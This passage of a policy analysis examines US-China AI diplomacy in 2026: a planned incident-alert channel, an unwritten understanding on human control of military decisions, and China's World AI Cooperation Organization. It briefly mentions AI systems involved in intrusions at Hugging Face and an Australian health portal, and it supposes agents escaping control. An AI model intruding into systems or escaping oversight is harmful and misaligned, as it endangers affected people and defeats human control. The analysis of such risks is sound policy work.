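Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said it would let each side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint reported that he warned against illusions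 about the two countries' differences and said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

The part about testing is new, because China doesn't belong to the Network and has had no regular way to compare methods with the American institute. But Bessent described an exchange of practices, not of results. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin on 24 November that the next question worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. That would be much harder for Washington, because its own early-access scheme is voluntary. A promise to China that American developers will test their models would go further than any federal requirement at home.

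Several basic facts about the channel are missing:

- Who runs it: neither government has publicly named an office. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave open what happens after an alert.
- What triggers a message: the White House did not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
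- Whether anyone has used it: there is no public sign of this. On 10 November Bessent was still talking about establishing the channel, and The Straits Times wrote after the Shenzhen meeting of an agreement "in principle to explore" one.

The two sides were supposed to deal with such details in November. Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary suggests that the two governments first define "major risk" and "serious loss of control", then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. An agreement on all of that would be at step 5 of the decision scale, higher than anything the consensus forums have attempted on AI. However, this is a commentator's list, and the American government hasn't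 endorsed it.

UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue and that preparations were under way within the framework for trade talks. Abiri's column of 24 November described the meeting as upcoming. It is uncertain whether the meeting took place.

Berkowitz says some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but so far it falls short of that comparison. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow had an annex specifying the teleprinters and the route of the cable. Each government agreed to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators have sent test messages ever since. In 1988 the two governments also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile, and they send those notices through offices staffed day and night. Two rivals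 can therefore run a step 4 procedure, but they have to write down who answers and by when.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, beside the APEC summit. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control at all times (Global Times, 2026). Trump had rejected global regulation of AI at the summit the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Yet he told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). He seems to object mainly to rules that other countries help write.

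The most notable result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks records this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it.

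Even Bessent's wording leaves the rule's scope unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes and then, in the same sentence, of "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor couldn't approve each shot in time. Those guns would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second, and without a written text, each navy can choose the version it prefers.

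Presidents Biden and Xi did better in November 2024, when they met alongside the APEC summit in Lima. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. This was also only a statement of principle, but other countries could read it and quote it to both governments.

| Item | Where it is recorded | Decision scale |
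|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments' September accounts | 3: two governments agreed to meet by a certain month |
| Incident channel | Both accounts, with no office, trigger or deadline | 1, or 4 if they add those details |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech | Not yet on the scale, because only one side has described it |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | 1 at most |

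Bessent also told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. But the summer's best-documented intrusions, at Hugging Face and in the Australian Medicare portal, both involved OpenAI's systems. He may have meant only attacks by criminals or foreign governments. Still, he leads the American side of the dialogue, and a Chinese official deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure to him would have noticed the remark.

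### China's own organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization has many more members than the bilateral dialogue, but it depends heavily on one great power, China. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it that autumn at the APEC summit in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions, according to Tanner and colleagues. It had 29 signatories in July 2026 and 38 founding members by November. It is still uncertain whether the agreement is in force, and the organisation hasn't announced any programme for testing or incident reporting.

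The United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the European Union did not sign in July, so the organisation began without the governments that have the most influence over American models and the most advanced chips. Several members, such as Indonesia and Vietnam, also take part in forums that include the United States, so joining doesn't necessarily mean choosing a side.

Although any country may apparently join, the organisation can fairly be listed with deals between great powers, because China proposed it, provides its headquarters and is the only member known to be among the leading developers of frontier AI. To test an unreleased model or report an incident inside a developer's laboratory, the organisation would mostly have to ask Chinese companies, and the Chinese government would decide whether they complied. A member that dislikes the terms can leave, but it would find no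 comparable developer among the other members.

How much the others can influence the organisation will depend largely on its decision rule, which official announcements don't give. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, has more than 100 members, including Britain, Germany and France, which joined as founders. But its most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, and China holds a little over a quarter, so it can block them alone. The new organisation could likewise have open membership and still give China a veto that no other member has.

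The organisation could also get warnings about flaws in Chinese models to all its members, which the bilateral channel can't do. Suppose a hospital in Laos, a member country, runs a Chinese model, and a flaw lets strangers read patient files. China has the power to order the developer to warn every member within three days. Beijing could set this up without American consent, and it would be a good way to show poorer countries that membership has practical benefits. For now, the organisation has made no known decision on testing, compute or incidents that goes beyond step 1.

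### Why a deal between two is attractive

The UN panel estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Their companies also build nearly all the leading models. If both governments required developers to report an escaped agent within a day, the rule would cover most of the world's frontier AI. The same rule in the other 19 APEC members would cover very little of it.

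These figures overstate the two governments' control. Neither can recall a model once someone has downloaded it, and Washington depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips. But Washington cut off foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models in June, so it can act quickly when it wants to.

Two governments can also move faster. The first talks on AI came four months after the agreement in Beijing, while the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue 22 months after deciding to do so in September 2024. The comparison somewhat favors the bilateral track, since the two presidents only had to send their trade negotiators, while the UN had to appoint 40 experts and invite everyone. Leaving out the other 19 delegations saves drafting time, but it doesn't resolve the hardest disagreement, which is between Washington and Beijing.

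Bargaining over several subjects at once probably helps more. The two governments are also negotiating over coal, farm products, rare earths and tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so one of them can make a concession on AI in return for something unrelated. The two presidents can also discuss weapons, which the UN's Global Dialogue is not allowed to do.

For now, Washington tolerates this approach. It voted against a UN panel and opposes global regulation, yet it has agreed to discuss testing and incidents with its main rival. Advocates of broader forums could fairly complain that this lets the least cooperative country choose the format, but they would still have to explain how to get the information from American developers without Washington.

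### What a two-party deal leaves out

Australia needed a warning when OpenAI's system got into its Medicare portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped, because neither the developer nor the victim was Chinese. The American proposal of September was for alerts about threats to national security, and a breach of a health insurance portal might not have qualified. The two governments have promised nothing to third countries, although those countries may well suffer most of the harm from models they didn't build.

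The 玉渊谭天 article asks for China's full participation and, in the same passage, proposes hearing from more countries. As a simple remedy, whichever government receives an alert could pass a short version to any country whose systems are affected.

Some secrecy is sensible because a government will report a flaw in a leading model only if it expects the other side to keep the details private. But the rules of the channel could be public even if the messages aren't. Anyone can read what Washington and Moscow agreed to in the 1988 missile agreement. But even American allies have only Bessent's account of the military understanding of November 2026, and they can't tell whether China understood it the same way.

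The arrangement also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and he or a successor could drop an unwritten promise without announcing it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the September agreements emphasized working-level contacts and crisis management, which suggested an effort to make the stability last. That is true of the two militaries, which are to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but nobody has announced a similar one for AI.

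Trade is the other danger, because the same two officials lead on both subjects and the AI talks were being prepared inside the trade framework. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Beijing might cancel the next AI meeting simply because it was scheduled alongside the trade talks. China did something similar after the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022. It cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks with the United States, including those on climate change and several military ones, which had little to do with the dispute.

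However, the AI track has already survived one dispute. Washington announced its rule on renting chips on 16 November and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but the two presidents met on the 19th and both spoke warmly. A meeting between officials on the 27th would be better evidence, but it isn't known whether they met.

A narrow routine may also outlast a broad dialogue. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Both governments still wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. An AI channel with a fixed threshold and two duty offices would have a similar chance of lasting, whereas a twice-yearly conversation between finance officials is much easier to cancel.

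### Do consensus forums bring the leaders together?

Arguably, APEC doesn't need to decide anything on frontier AI as long as its summit brings the American and Chinese presidents to the same city. A president can attend a summit with 20 other leaders even when a state visit would look like a concession. There is some evidence for this. Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when APEC met in San Francisco in 2023, which led to one round in Geneva the following May. They made their statement on nuclear weapons when APEC met in Lima in 2024. In 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan the day before APEC's summit opened in Gyeongju and agreed on a trade truce.

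Trump and Xi made more progress outside a forum in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing they agreed to start the dialogue, and after Xi's visit to Washington they announced the incident channel. The Shenzhen summit added an unwritten understanding about military decisions. It may also have served as a deadline, since the promise to talk "by November" fitted its date and officials have to prepare something when their presidents are about to meet. But the summit produced no office, trigger or date for the channel.

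The other APEC members gained little. Their text almost entirely left out the word AI, while the two presidents discussed the subject separately. Trump, Xi and President Putin also held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) claims that they signed a declaration on strategic stability, security and energy. The signing is unconfirmed, and the article doesn't list AI among the declaration's subjects.

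APEC helped by giving Trump and Xi an occasion to meet without either having to visit the other. Its consensus rule and working groups played no part, so a forum that votes, or one that never adopts a text, would have served equally well. The forum itself suffers if the host cares only about the private meeting. In the summer, American officials were already treating the G20, a group of large economies, this way. They stripped down the agenda for its Miami summit and cast the event as a backdrop for Trump and Xi, according to sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

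That summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026, at a golf resort Trump owns. Trump told Fox News that Xi will come and that the two will meet, according to Аргументы и факты's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, he told reporters that China would be represented but did not say by whom, according to Realitatea. Putin is not expected, and Russia's foreign minister will lead its delegation.

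New technologies are on the programme, but Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a joint decision on testing or incidents is very unlikely. If Xi does come, he and Trump could still name the two offices that will answer the incident channel without needing any other G20 member's consent.
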